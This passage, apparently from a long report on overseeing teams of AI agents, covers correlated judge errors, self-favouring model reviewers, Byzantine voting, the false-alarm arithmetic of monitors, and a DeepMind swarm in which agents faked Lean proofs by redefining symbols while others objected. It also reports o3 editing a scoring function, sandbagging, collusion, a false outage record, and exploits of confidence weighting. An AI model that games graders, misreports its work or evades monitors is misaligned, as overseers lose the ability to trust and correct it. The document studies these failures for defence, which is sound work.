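| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 92% | 93.3% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 78% | 91.5% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

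The three frontier models come from three competing companies, but their errors are still the most strongly correlated in the table. On a second set of questions, about safety, they averaged 71% individually but only 68% by majority vote. The mixed panel has the most independent information, and its majority vote was the most accurate on the safety questions, at 71.3%. On the first set it still lost to the three frontier models, because its weaker members were wrong too often for their independence to make up for it.

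Using models from different developers therefore helps less than one might expect. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 when one model answers repeatedly, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between families. Most of the reduction comes from using different models, and little from using different developers. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found no benefit from choosing an auditor from another family. In that study, a second model helped when it erred differently from the first, for instance when a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict was paired with a decisive one. The auditor whose errors least resembled those of the judge it replaced improved results by 10 percentage points, and the one whose errors most resembled them by 3. These figures come from only six set-ups.

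A developer can test for such differences. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair of models' answers compressed together. Two texts with similar structure compress better as one file than separately. After correcting for length and for how often each character appeared, pairs that compressed poorly together shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen for this diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable random groups. The gain is modest, but a developer can choose groups this way without knowing the right answers.

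People may be a better source of independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

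A majority vote can also overrule the one agent that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test in which at least one of fifteen models gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. The majority got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. If only one agent in fifteen notices that a test log has been doctored, a majority vote will overrule it. It seems wiser to let a single objection trigger a check of the evidence, and to keep the vote for harsher steps such as suspending an agent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) partly supports this. Its model, fitted to the votes of 28 language models, shows that shared errors can change how many votes a committee should require, depending on how harmful a false acceptance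 is compared with a false rejection.

All these correlations come from questions with fixed answers, and agents watching one another for sabotage might vary more in what they miss. But agents that share a model also share its inclinations, so they can fail together for that reason too. In the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, which ran almost entirely on one model, agents rarely refused to take part.

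### Leniency towards similar models

Agents that share errors are likely to miss the same things. Models also tend to rate work more highly when it resembles their own, so a reviewer may overrate a deviant's work if both are copies of one model.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then each rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. The bias shrank slightly when the researchers revealed who had written each answer, so the models don't need a label to favour their own work.

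Judges also favor answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open models in which no judge rated its own answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from judges of other families. Much of this seems to come from familiarity. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

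The bias also extends beyond models of the same family. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

These studies measured opinions of answers, and an agent that likes a copy's prose might still recognise that the copy has faked a test. But the saboteur in the Codex experiment often got its distortions accepted by presenting them as sound method, and a reviewer that finds the argument familiar is more likely to accept it. Not letting copies of a model review one another is a simple precaution, though Goel and colleagues' results suggest that it will remove only part of the bias.

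### Tests of Byzantine voting with language models

The Byzantine theorem shows that a method for reaching agreement exists, but language models mostly don't find one when simply told to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number, saw everyone's proposals and reasons, and had no stake in the result. A run succeeded if two thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all of them held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers.

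With no liars present, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Larger groups succeeded less often. Warning the larger model that liars might be present, when there were none, cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. This resembles the chemistry-laboratory experiment, in which general warnings made agents refuse harmless requests.

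When the researchers added between one and four liars to eight honest agents, success fell further. The groups rarely settled on an invalid number and mostly ran out of time. That is reassuring if the danger is a bad decision, but not if the group is voting on whether to suspend the liar. If a suspect keeps its access while the others deliberate, the liar needs only a stalemate to keep operating.

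Ordinary code can do the part that the models do badly. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and up to several liars. They added a classical filter that discards the highest and lowest proposals, as many at each end as there are liars, before an honest agent sees the rest. In one set of trials, agents without the filter agreed in one of ten trials with two liars and three of ten with four. With the filter, they agreed every time. The filter also worked when the researchers set it for six liars but included fewer or none, which matters because the true number is usually unknown.

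The model was small, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, and the task suited the filter. The liars were told to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and a liar that proposed moderate numbers could have got through. Numbers are also easy to sort, but agents usually need to agree on things that aren't, such as a diagnosis or an accusation.

Text is harder to filter. Xu and colleagues tested attackers that voted the same way as the honest agents but corrupted the reasoning behind the vote. With the threshold set to reject 5% of honest explanations, a trained model that compared the meaning of texts caught at most 8% of the attacks, while a simpler test of wording caught between 38% and 80%. The honest explanations differed more from one another than the attacks differed from them. When the researchers imposed a stricter format, the variation among honest explanations shrank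 twentyfold and the attacks became easier to detect. This gives developers who want agents to check one another a reason to require a fixed format.

Some results seem to exceed the Byzantine limit, which is two malicious members in a group of seven. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) weighted each agent's answer by its confidence, and report that groups of seven reached the right answer every time with six malicious members. But the limit assumes the worst possible liars, and the "malicious" agents in the pilot experiments were weaker models that made honest mistakes. Each test also had only ten questions, and the researchers picked ones that strong models did well on and weak models did badly on. The method may be good at finding the most competent agent, which is a different task from resisting a dishonest one.

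Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, showed that an agent can exploit confidence weighting by lying about its confidence. Their groups had four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one adversary that always claimed complete confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, with every agent connected to every other, confidence weighting reduced the agents' average accuracy from 69.0% to 14.3%. Lee and colleagues' alternative ignores what agents claim about themselves. Each agent scores the answers it receives, discards up to three that it rates below its own, and then revises its answer. This method kept accuracy at 69.5%.

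This agrees with the Codex experiment, which suggested that a peer should check the work and ignore the author's assurances. It also brings back the problem of shared errors. Each agent scores answers with its own model, so if one copy rates a falsehood as correct, the others probably will too.

### A false record with no deviant

Voting and Byzantine methods assume that the trouble comes from particular members. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* (2026) describes a simulation in which the trouble did not come from particular members. Five agents ran a fictional service company, one each for operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance. They had email, chat, work tickets and a billing system, and had to deal with an outage at an important customer, a medical firm. Evidence about the cause arrived gradually, and the decisive facts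 reached everyone in the fifth round.

The cause involved a decision to hold back an approval. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" and didn't mention that decision. The engineering agent built on finance's note and described a sequence of releases, also without mentioning the hold. The operations agent read engineering's note and marked the job as under observation. By the sixth round, the company's records were consistent with each other but omitted the cause.

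Even after the decisive evidence, the agents wrote five more reports that kept to their earlier accounts. The billing system's final record showed the outage clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a credit and a review. The agents' own written reasons contradicted that entry. The author remarks that this would count as misconduct in a person.

A vote among the five agents would presumably have confirmed the false record, and a search for the deviant would have found no agent to suspend. A single agent handling the same scenario did not drift. The author suggests that each agent shortened the account to fit its own job, later agents inherited the shortened version, and none thought it was its job to reopen the question.

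The simulation shows that this can happen but not how often, because the author reworked the scenario until the drift appeared and gives no failure rate. In the abandoned versions, agents stayed accurate when they saw the raw evidence early, when they were instructed to revise outdated explanations, and when they all worked from one shared document. The author dropped these features because they made the test too easy, but a company that wanted accurate records could adopt all of them.

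Broader evidence suggests that dividing work among agents can weaken their standards. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. The teams were better at achieving business goals but followed the rules for model behavior less closely. Judging from the transcripts, this happened because agents working on a narrow part of a problem lost sight of ethical limits that applied to the whole, and because aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones.

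## An appointed monitor and the arithmetic of rare deviants

In the fictional service company, no agent had the job of checking whether the shared account of the outage was still true. A developer can appoint a monitor to do this. A monitor can read whole transcripts, whereas peers usually see only messages and finished files, and it doesn't have to win a vote before it raises an alarm. But because deviants are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it is quite accurate.

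### What an alarm is worth

If ten of 10,000 runs are deviant, a monitor that catches 90% of deviant runs and has a 1% false alarm rate would flag nine of the ten. It would also flag 1% of the other 9,990 runs, or about 100. Only about 8% of these 109 alarms would be for deviant runs.

The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is

share of alarms that are right = (c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b)),

where b is the base rate, c is the share of deviant runs that the monitor catches and f is its false alarm rate. Odds make it easier to follow. Before any alarm, the odds that a run is deviant are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies them by c/f, which is 0.9/0.01 = 90, so they become 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11.

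Lowering the false alarm rate would do far more to make alarms trustworthy than catching the one deviant the monitor misses. By the same formula, a monitor that caught all ten deviants would be right in 9% of its alarms. A monitor that still caught nine but had a false alarm rate of 0.1% would be right in 47%.

An alarm that is right 8% of the time can still be useful. If staff have time to read 100 transcripts, a random selection will contain 0.1 deviant runs on average, while 100 flagged transcripts will contain about eight. With 11 false alarms for every true one, acting on an alarm before anyone has read the transcript is justified only if letting a deviant continue would do more than 11 times as much harm as interrupting an innocent agent. Delaying a code change for ten minutes probably meets that test, but revoking the password of an agent that runs a payment system may not.

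### A second monitor

Suppose a second monitor with the same error rates checks the 109 flagged runs, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. On average it flags 8.1 of the nine deviant runs and one of the 100 innocent ones, so a run that both monitors flag is deviant 89% of the time. However, requiring both monitors to flag a run lowers the share of deviants caught from 90% to 81%.

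Most of this gain disappears if the monitors make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the second monitor repeats one of the first's false alarms with probability f + ρ(1 − f). This probability is 1% if the errors are independent and about 40% at the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli found among nine models from seven developers. The table applies this formula to the same 10,000 runs. Its correlation of 0.68 is what *LLMs as a Jury* reported when one model answered repeatedly.

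| Correlation between the monitors' errors | Deviant runs flagged by both | Innocent runs flagged by both | Double alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 8.1 | 1.0 | 89% |
| 0.39 (different models) | 8.5 | 39.6 | 18% |
| 0.68 (one model asked twice) | 8.7 | 68.3 | 11% |
| 1 (identical verdicts) | 9.0 | 99.9 | 8% |

Monitors that read transcripts may share more or fewer of their errors than this, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number, since even a correlation of 0.1 would cut the share of double alarms that are correct from 89% to 43%. A copy of the first monitor therefore adds little, and a different model may add less than a developer expects. A second check that relies on different evidence is probably better. In the invented refund page example, rerunning the 40 tests would show whether the results file was false, whether or not a second model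 flagged the tester's transcript.

A developer can also appoint a model it does not trust as the monitor. The main weakness is that the monitor may collude with the agent it watches, and Anthropic found collusion in its experiments with groups of Claude agents.

### How rare deviants are

The example assumed ten deviants in 10,000 runs, and published rates vary too widely to replace that assumption with one number. In SWE-chat, a public dataset, Zhang found severe misbehaviour at rates of 1.9% for evading a monitor and 1.8% for overselling results. In sessions from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. With the example's monitor, about 64% of alarms would be correct at a base rate of 1.9%, and about 8% at 0.1%. The same monitor could therefore work well at one company and give mostly false alarms at another.

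The rates themselves are also uncertain. Transluce had 3,671 sessions to check for monitor evasion. Even if none of them contained any, a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of about 0.08%. The rates also come from an AI judge, which raises some false alarms. If the judge caught 90% of severe cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the other sessions, a measured rate of 1.9% would mean a true rate of about 1%.

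The Transluce sessions are some evidence against so many false alarms. The judge flagged at most about 0.1% of them as severe, so its false alarm rate there was no higher than that. The rate may have been higher on the public sessions, which came from other users and other projects. Zhang also designed the scoring rules to avoid wrongly calling a case severe. The difference between the two datasets is therefore probably real, but it doesn't show which models behave better, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

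Base rates also change as developers release new models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is good news, but a lower base rate makes each alarm less likely to be right. If the base rate fell from 0.1% to 0.01% and the monitor stayed the same, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be right. Staff who have seen a hundred false alarms in a row may stop reading new ones carefully.

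### AI auditors on labelled transcripts

Hall and Thompson tested how close actual monitors come to 90% and 1%, using transcripts that METR had published in October 2025. The transcripts came from capable models working on METR's test tasks, and human reviewers had labelled a subset for misbehaviour. They reran METR's tests with two of the original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

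The auditors had to detect two kinds of misbehaviour. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to get a better score. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 had to solve a programming problem and edited the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass. All the auditors recognised this as reward hacking. Sandbagging means hiding one's true ability by doing badly on purpose. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

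These catch rates are impressive, but a 5% false alarm rate is a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the test, gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which means 40% of alarms are correct. If the auditor catches nearly all misbehaviour and has a 5% false alarm rate, that ratio implies misbehaviour in about 3% of runs. In the example with ten deviants in 10,000 runs, an auditor that caught 98% of them at the same false alarm rate would raise about 500 false alarms, or about 50 for each real catch.

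The sandbagging result may also be optimistic. In most of those cases, someone had instructed a model to sabotage its task and then removed the instructions from its written reasoning. An agent that developed the same aim on its own might leave different traces, and the test can't show whether they would be easier or harder to find.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't good enough where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is on average. An estimate can allow for false alarms even when nobody knows which alarms are false. If a monitor flags a share m of runs, the base rate is

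b = (m − f) / (c − f).

In the original example, the monitor flags 1.089% of runs, and the formula gives (1.089 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 0.1%, the true base rate. But the developer needs to know the false alarm rate very precisely. If the developer believes it is 1% but it is really 0.9%, the monitor flags 0.989% of runs and the estimated base rate is negative. The method therefore works better for fairly common misbehaviour, such as overselling results, than for rare sabotage.

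Two of the models that Hall and Thompson wanted to test, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have changed this, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A developer who relies on a monitor should count refusals separately, because a transcript that the monitor declined to read can otherwise be mistaken for one in which it found nothing.

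When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it already knew that the swarm had misbehaved, so the base rate was high and false alarms mattered less. METR worried instead that its main analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The auditors in the Codex experiment had a similar weakness when they accepted the saboteur's documentation as justification. METR also warned that its method would not be reliable if the analysts themselves were deceptive. Hall and Thompson have not yet tested whether a model judges other models from its own developer fairly, and the studies in which judges favoured related models give some reason to doubt that it does.

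### Searching a very large record

Anthropic has faced much lower base rates than any of these. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It used an AI agent to search for the relevant ones, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. That set, which contained the fourth case, was discovered in August 2026 while Anthropic was collecting material to share with METR.

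A monitor's catch rate doesn't measure this kind of failure, in which the monitor never receives the transcript. Anthropic responded by searching about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious.

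The first stage checked whether an agent might have been online, which is simpler to judge than whether it had behaved badly. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate, applied to all 481 million transcripts, would have produced 4.8 million false alarms. Even after the first stage, a reviewer with a 0.1% false alarm rate would have passed about 9,000 innocent transcripts on to people. Narrowing the search by what an agent was able to do is therefore a good way to reduce false alarms, if the developer has a reliable record of what the agent could do.

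The search found all four known cases, which is encouraging, but four cases make a small test. A search that catches 70% of such cases would find all four about a quarter of the time, so this one may have missed a few others. Anthropic had good reason to search broadly, and the fact that it found nothing further makes a large number of serious incidents unlikely but does not rule out a handful.

People still seem to catch sabotage that an automated search misses. In a test of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model, the automated auditor, working alone, identified only one of three saboteur models. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the auditor had scored as most concerning. The scores were therefore useful even where the auditor's report missed the sabotage. A developer with limited time for inspection may do better to read the highest-scoring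 transcripts than to wait for a firm verdict from the monitor.

Inspections can also deter misconduct. In the standard economic argument, an agent behaves if the chance of an inspection multiplied by the penalty exceeds what it would gain from misbehaving. If a developer inspects one run in a hundred, the penalty has to be more than a hundred times the gain. People can't pay unlimited fines, but a developer sets the penalties in an AI model's training and can make them very large. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) works out when this reasoning holds for agents that can hide what they did.

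They found that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance which runs will be audited. If the agent can erase the evidence, larger penalties are no longer enough. The developer then has to reduce the gain from misconduct, for example by giving credit for stopping, or make concealment harder. The violations that remain under stronger auditing are also better hidden, so fewer alarms don't necessarily mean that behaviour has improved.

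This theoretical result assumes that agents understand the rules and respond to incentives, which trained models may do only roughly. It still gives a practical reason to keep transcripts where the agents can't edit them, which would also help an ordinary monitor.

### Stepping in before the agent acts

Most of these monitors read a transcript after the run, when the harm may already have happened. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) tests a monitor that intervenes before an agent makes a costly mistake. The "rogue" agents in this paper are confused and do not knowingly work against anyone, so they are not deviant in the sense used here, but one of them can still ruin a whole team's work.

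The main test was a detective game in which agents had to pick a culprit from a line-up. In one version, one agent knew what the culprit looked like and the other knew what all the suspects looked like, so they had to exchange questions and answers. The first agent could end the game at any time by accusing someone, even if unsure. The models often struggled when the instructions used the words "accuse", "suspect" and "culprit". Barbi and colleagues thought safety training might be responsible, so they rewrote the task to have the agents give an award to a winner.

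The monitor did not read the agents' messages for signs of error. It looked at how uncertain the model was when it named a suspect. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the spread of those probabilities can be measured by their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

If the model gives two suspects a 50% probability each, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives one 97% and the other 3%, the entropy is about 0.2 bits. Barbi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on earlier games to predict whether the team would succeed, using entropy, two related measures and the number of turns played. When the predicted chance of success fell below a threshold, the system restarted the game, with a limit of one or two restarts.

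With one restart, the share of games won in this version rose by 6 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 10 to 11 for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for Llama in games with 14 suspects and two restarts. In another version, where all the agents had the same powers but different clues, the gains were 4 to 7 points. The paper's published edition also reports a gain of 2.5% on code generation.

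Barbi and colleagues then used a fishing game in which agents share a stock of fish that recovers only if they leave enough in the water. The system can't put back fish that the agents have already caught, so the monitor could only return them to their last discussion, with no memory of the first attempt. With one Qwen model, the monitor raised the share of games in which the stock survived from 35% to 55%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 20 points, so this evidence is much weaker than that from the detective game. With GPT-4o, the stock always survived even without the monitor, but the agents used it somewhat more efficiently with the monitor.

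The team's win rate depended on the type of intervention. In the first version of the detective game, Qwen 2.5 won 59.8% of games without any intervention, 70.1% with one restart and 72.2% with two. When the system reset only the step of the agent that had triggered the alarm and left the conversation as it was, the team won 56.6%, probably because the agent could reread the false or confusing messages. Das and colleagues saw something similar when aligned agents inherited notes from misaligned ones. Replacing an agent achieves little if its successor starts from the same corrupted record.

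Barbi and colleagues examined 50 of the monitor's alarms and found a visible problem in 76% of them. In nearly half, an agent had shared false information. In others, an agent kept asking about the same suspect, forgot its role or forgot something it had been told. The alarms were therefore right far more often than the 8% in the opening example, but mainly because failure was common. Without intervention, Qwen's teams lost about four games in ten. At a failure rate of 40%, even if a monitor caught only half of the failures and wrongly flagged a fifth of the successes, 63% of its alarms would be correct.

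False alarms also did little harm, because a needless restart only made the game longer. Games took about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many turns with one restart and 1.6 to 1.9 times as many with two. Developers could use the same approach with real agents wherever an action is easy to postpone or repeat. It would be less useful against a deliberate saboteur, which may be certain about what it is doing. Agent F in the Codex experiment firmly defended its false rescaling and repeatedly restored it, so a monitor that looks for hesitation might have missed it. The method also needs earlier games with known outcomes to learn from, and developers have few confirmed examples of serious sabotage.

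### Overseeing a thousand agents

Anthropic combined early and late checks for the 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. As Martin describes, each agent's isolated virtual machine had no internet access and reached the code repository and database only through a gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. An automated monitor reviewed every action afterwards, so it could find problems the classifier had missed but couldn't prevent them.

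When a classifier checks every action, false alarms accumulate. If each agent takes 1,000 actions and the classifier wrongly flags one innocent action in a thousand, an innocent agent has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finishing the run without a false alarm. In a team of 1,000 innocent agents, about 630 would trigger at least one. To keep the share of wrongly flagged agents to 1%, the classifier would have to be wrong only about once in 100,000 actions. These numbers are invented, but they show why a classifier that seems very accurate on single commands can't be allowed to suspend an agent at every alarm. Blocking the one command and letting the agent continue is more proportionate.

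The task also made oversight easier. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and a grader tested each submission. An invalid proof would fail, so no monitor had to judge whether an agent's mathematics was honest. The team used only a third as many tokens as Anthropic's earlier proof, so agents can evidently work efficiently under close supervision. Martin calls the run a toy experiment, and a successful proof doesn't show how many deviants the monitors would have caught. Most teams also produce work, such as business advice or ordinary software, that no program can check so completely.

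A large team is also harder to oversee for a monitor that looks at agents or actions one at a time. Anderson cites the GTG-1002 incident, in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because someone had deliberately divided harmful tasks among a group of agents. A monitor can have excellent catch and false alarm rates on single transcripts and still miss such a case, because no single transcript contains the whole plan. The monitor would have to compare what different agents are doing, and a shared database of tasks and notes like the one in Martin's team is a natural place to start.

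## A hundred agents, faked proofs and the agents that objected

The 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem worked under a grader that rejected invalid proofs. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a similar task with a weaker grader, and one of them found a way to fool it. The cheat spread, and about a quarter of the agents objected. Nobody had planted a saboteur or appointed a monitor. The researchers wanted to see how a swarm collaborates and had not planned to test whether it would cheat (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*). *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' paper on the experiment, documents a clear case of agents resisting their peers without being asked.

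### The task and the rewards

All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 472* that they were asked to prove 71 mathematical statements, ranging from simple problems to unproven conjectures. They wrote their proofs in Lean, as Anthropic's agents did. The agents had the same core instructions but different mathematical personas, and the technology site tbreak reports that the researchers presented them as peers at a scientific conference.

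The agents could post on a public bulletin board, send one another private messages and read a shared library. Whenever the grader accepted a proof, the system copied the file to the library. The agents could also send the organisers private feedback about "bugs or grievances", but nobody monitored that channel during the run.

The researchers told the agents to collaborate, but the scoring made them compete. A problem closed as soon as one agent submitted an accepted proof, so an agent halfway through an honest proof got nothing if another agent's proof was accepted first.

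The instructions said that proofs had to be genuine, and that the system would detect any attempt to bypass verification and give it zero credit. Only the grader enforced this. It looked for forbidden keywords, confirmed that the agent hadn't edited the text of the theorem, and had Lean check the file. It did not check whether the theorem's meaning had changed.

### How the cheat spread

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 of the 71 problems. Then a bug in the grader's code caused it to misread an answer from an agent called prover-theta. The agent found a way around the bug, and then noticed that it could change the meaning of a theorem's symbols without changing the theorem's text. This is like proving that every even number above two is the sum of two primes after defining "prime" to mean "whole number".

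The cheat spread largely through the library. The grader accepted the fake proofs and the system published them there, so agents looking for proof strategies found the cheat and worked out how to copy it. Later, agents also shared it by message. Within 27 minutes, the grader had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved. These were probably the harder ones, yet the swarm averaged about 48 seconds per problem, compared with about 92 seconds while it was honest.

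Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the instructions and used the cheat |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware solvers | 62 | Carried on with real mathematics and never noticed |

The figures in press reports are largely accurate but need context. Сизов (2026), in *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного*, writes that the agents "solved" 34 extremely hard problems in 27 minutes, including the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials. Both figures are correct, but the 34 were the problems that were left, and a fake proof of a famous conjecture is probably about as easy to write as a fake proof of an exercise. About a quarter of the agents did resist, though the share was 63% among the 38 that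 knew about the cheat. Objectors also outnumbered cheaters by 24 to 14, if exploiters and converts are counted together. These totals cover the whole run, so they don't support Сизов's implication that the resistance grew until it overtook the cheating.

The converts went from honest work to cheating within minutes. The threat of zero credit deterred Prover-mu until it saw the grader accept its peers' fake proofs. It then wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Prover-nu tried to beat the cheaters with honest proofs, and started cheating after they took problems it was working on. Prover-zeta recorded an "ethical dilemma" and then cheated faster as the pool of open problems shrank. All three knowingly broke the rule, so they count as deviant, although a test an hour earlier would probably have found them aligned.

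### What the objectors did

Prover-rho reproduced the fault on its own machine but refused to submit a fake proof. It wrote on the public board that all the problems had been hacked and that it had told the organisers. It called the conference "a sham" and quit.

Prover-beta told its peers in private messages that someone had "swindled" them and that the proofs in the library were fake. It filed reports demanding disqualifications and wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored integrity. Prover-phi recognised that the proofs were mathematically absurd and demanded that the organisers strip the cheaters of credit and reopen the problems.

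Several agents proposed fixes to the grader, such as a check that each proof matches the original statement. Two of them, prover-zeta and prover-iota, had used the cheat themselves, so an agent that joins in misconduct can sometimes still help expose it.

The boycott probably did little to hinder the cheaters. A strike pressures organisers who know about it and need the work, but these organisers weren't following the complaints. Because each problem went to whoever submitted first, an honest agent that stopped working also left more problems for the cheaters.

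The objectors tried to report the cheating through an official channel, using it roughly as intended, but nobody was reading the reports. Clark notes that the tool was for bugs or grievances, and fake proofs that exploit a faulty grader and take other agents' credit are arguably both. Sizov reports that the objectors turned to the tool after failing to get support elsewhere, but makes them sound more inventive than they were by saying they repurposed a tool for reporting software faults.

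A case study can't isolate why these 24 agents objected when 14 others cheated. The agents shared a model and core instructions, so the difference must have come from their personas, from chance, or from what each agent saw. The competition may have encouraged objections, because the cheaters were taking credit that honest agents were competing for. Some agents may also have objected because they suspected a test, since prover-phi guessed that the exercise was a test of alignment. An agent that objects because it thinks somebody is testing it may stay silent in ordinary work. In the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier, no agent reported to a human.

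The timeline and percentages describe one run. tbreak reports that the same split between cheaters, converts and whistleblowers appeared in independent runs, but doesn't give the number of runs. The behaviour is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but 24% is not a general rate of objection. The agents read one another's messages, so they weren't 100 independent trials, and one persuasive post could account for several objections.

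### Exposed but not stopped

The objecting agents noticed the faked proofs, judged them correctly and reported them, but containment failed at the fourth step, when someone had to act on the reports. Other agents read the warnings but had no way to dispute an accepted proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author. The organisers had that power, but they weren't reading the complaints. Paglieri and colleagues call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

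An attentive organiser could have limited the damage. If the fakes arrived at a steady rate, freezing the grader ten minutes after the discovery would have kept about 21 of the 34 problems open.

The agents had an unusually good chance of detecting this cheat because they could check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. An agent that doubted a file could open it, see that the symbols no longer had their usual meaning, and reproduce the trick. An instant proof of a famous open conjecture is also suspicious in itself. The saboteur in the Codex experiment was harder to catch because its false rescaling looked like an ordinary choice of method. But being able to check a proof helps only if someone checks the right thing. The grader ran Lean on every fake and accepted it, and most of the agents noticed nothing, though they all had the same mathematical ability as prover-rho.

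### The 62 that never noticed

Paglieri and colleagues attribute this to speed, because the exploiters had gone through the open problems before most agents knew that a cheat existed. None of the four groups consists of agents that knew about the cheat and did nothing, so the 62 were not bystanders in the usual sense. That is encouraging, though such a broad classification could miss a few agents that quietly declined to cheat.

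Not knowing about the cheat also kept these agents from being tempted to use it. Agents that found it in the library could see how to use it. If the other 62 had found it there and split in the same proportions as the 38, there would have been about 39 more objectors but also about 23 more cheaters. It would have been safer for them to hear about the cheat first from an objector who didn't explain how it worked.

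The bulletin board and private messages made such a warning possible, and Clark sees this as a reason to give agents open channels. The same channels let people monitor what the agents tell one another. But prover-rho posted its warning after the problems had gone, and busy agents may not read a message board.

### Warnings before and after a cheat succeeds

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test when warnings work. Most of the agents ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents that couldn't complete the task to write "ABORT" and explain why.

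When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work.

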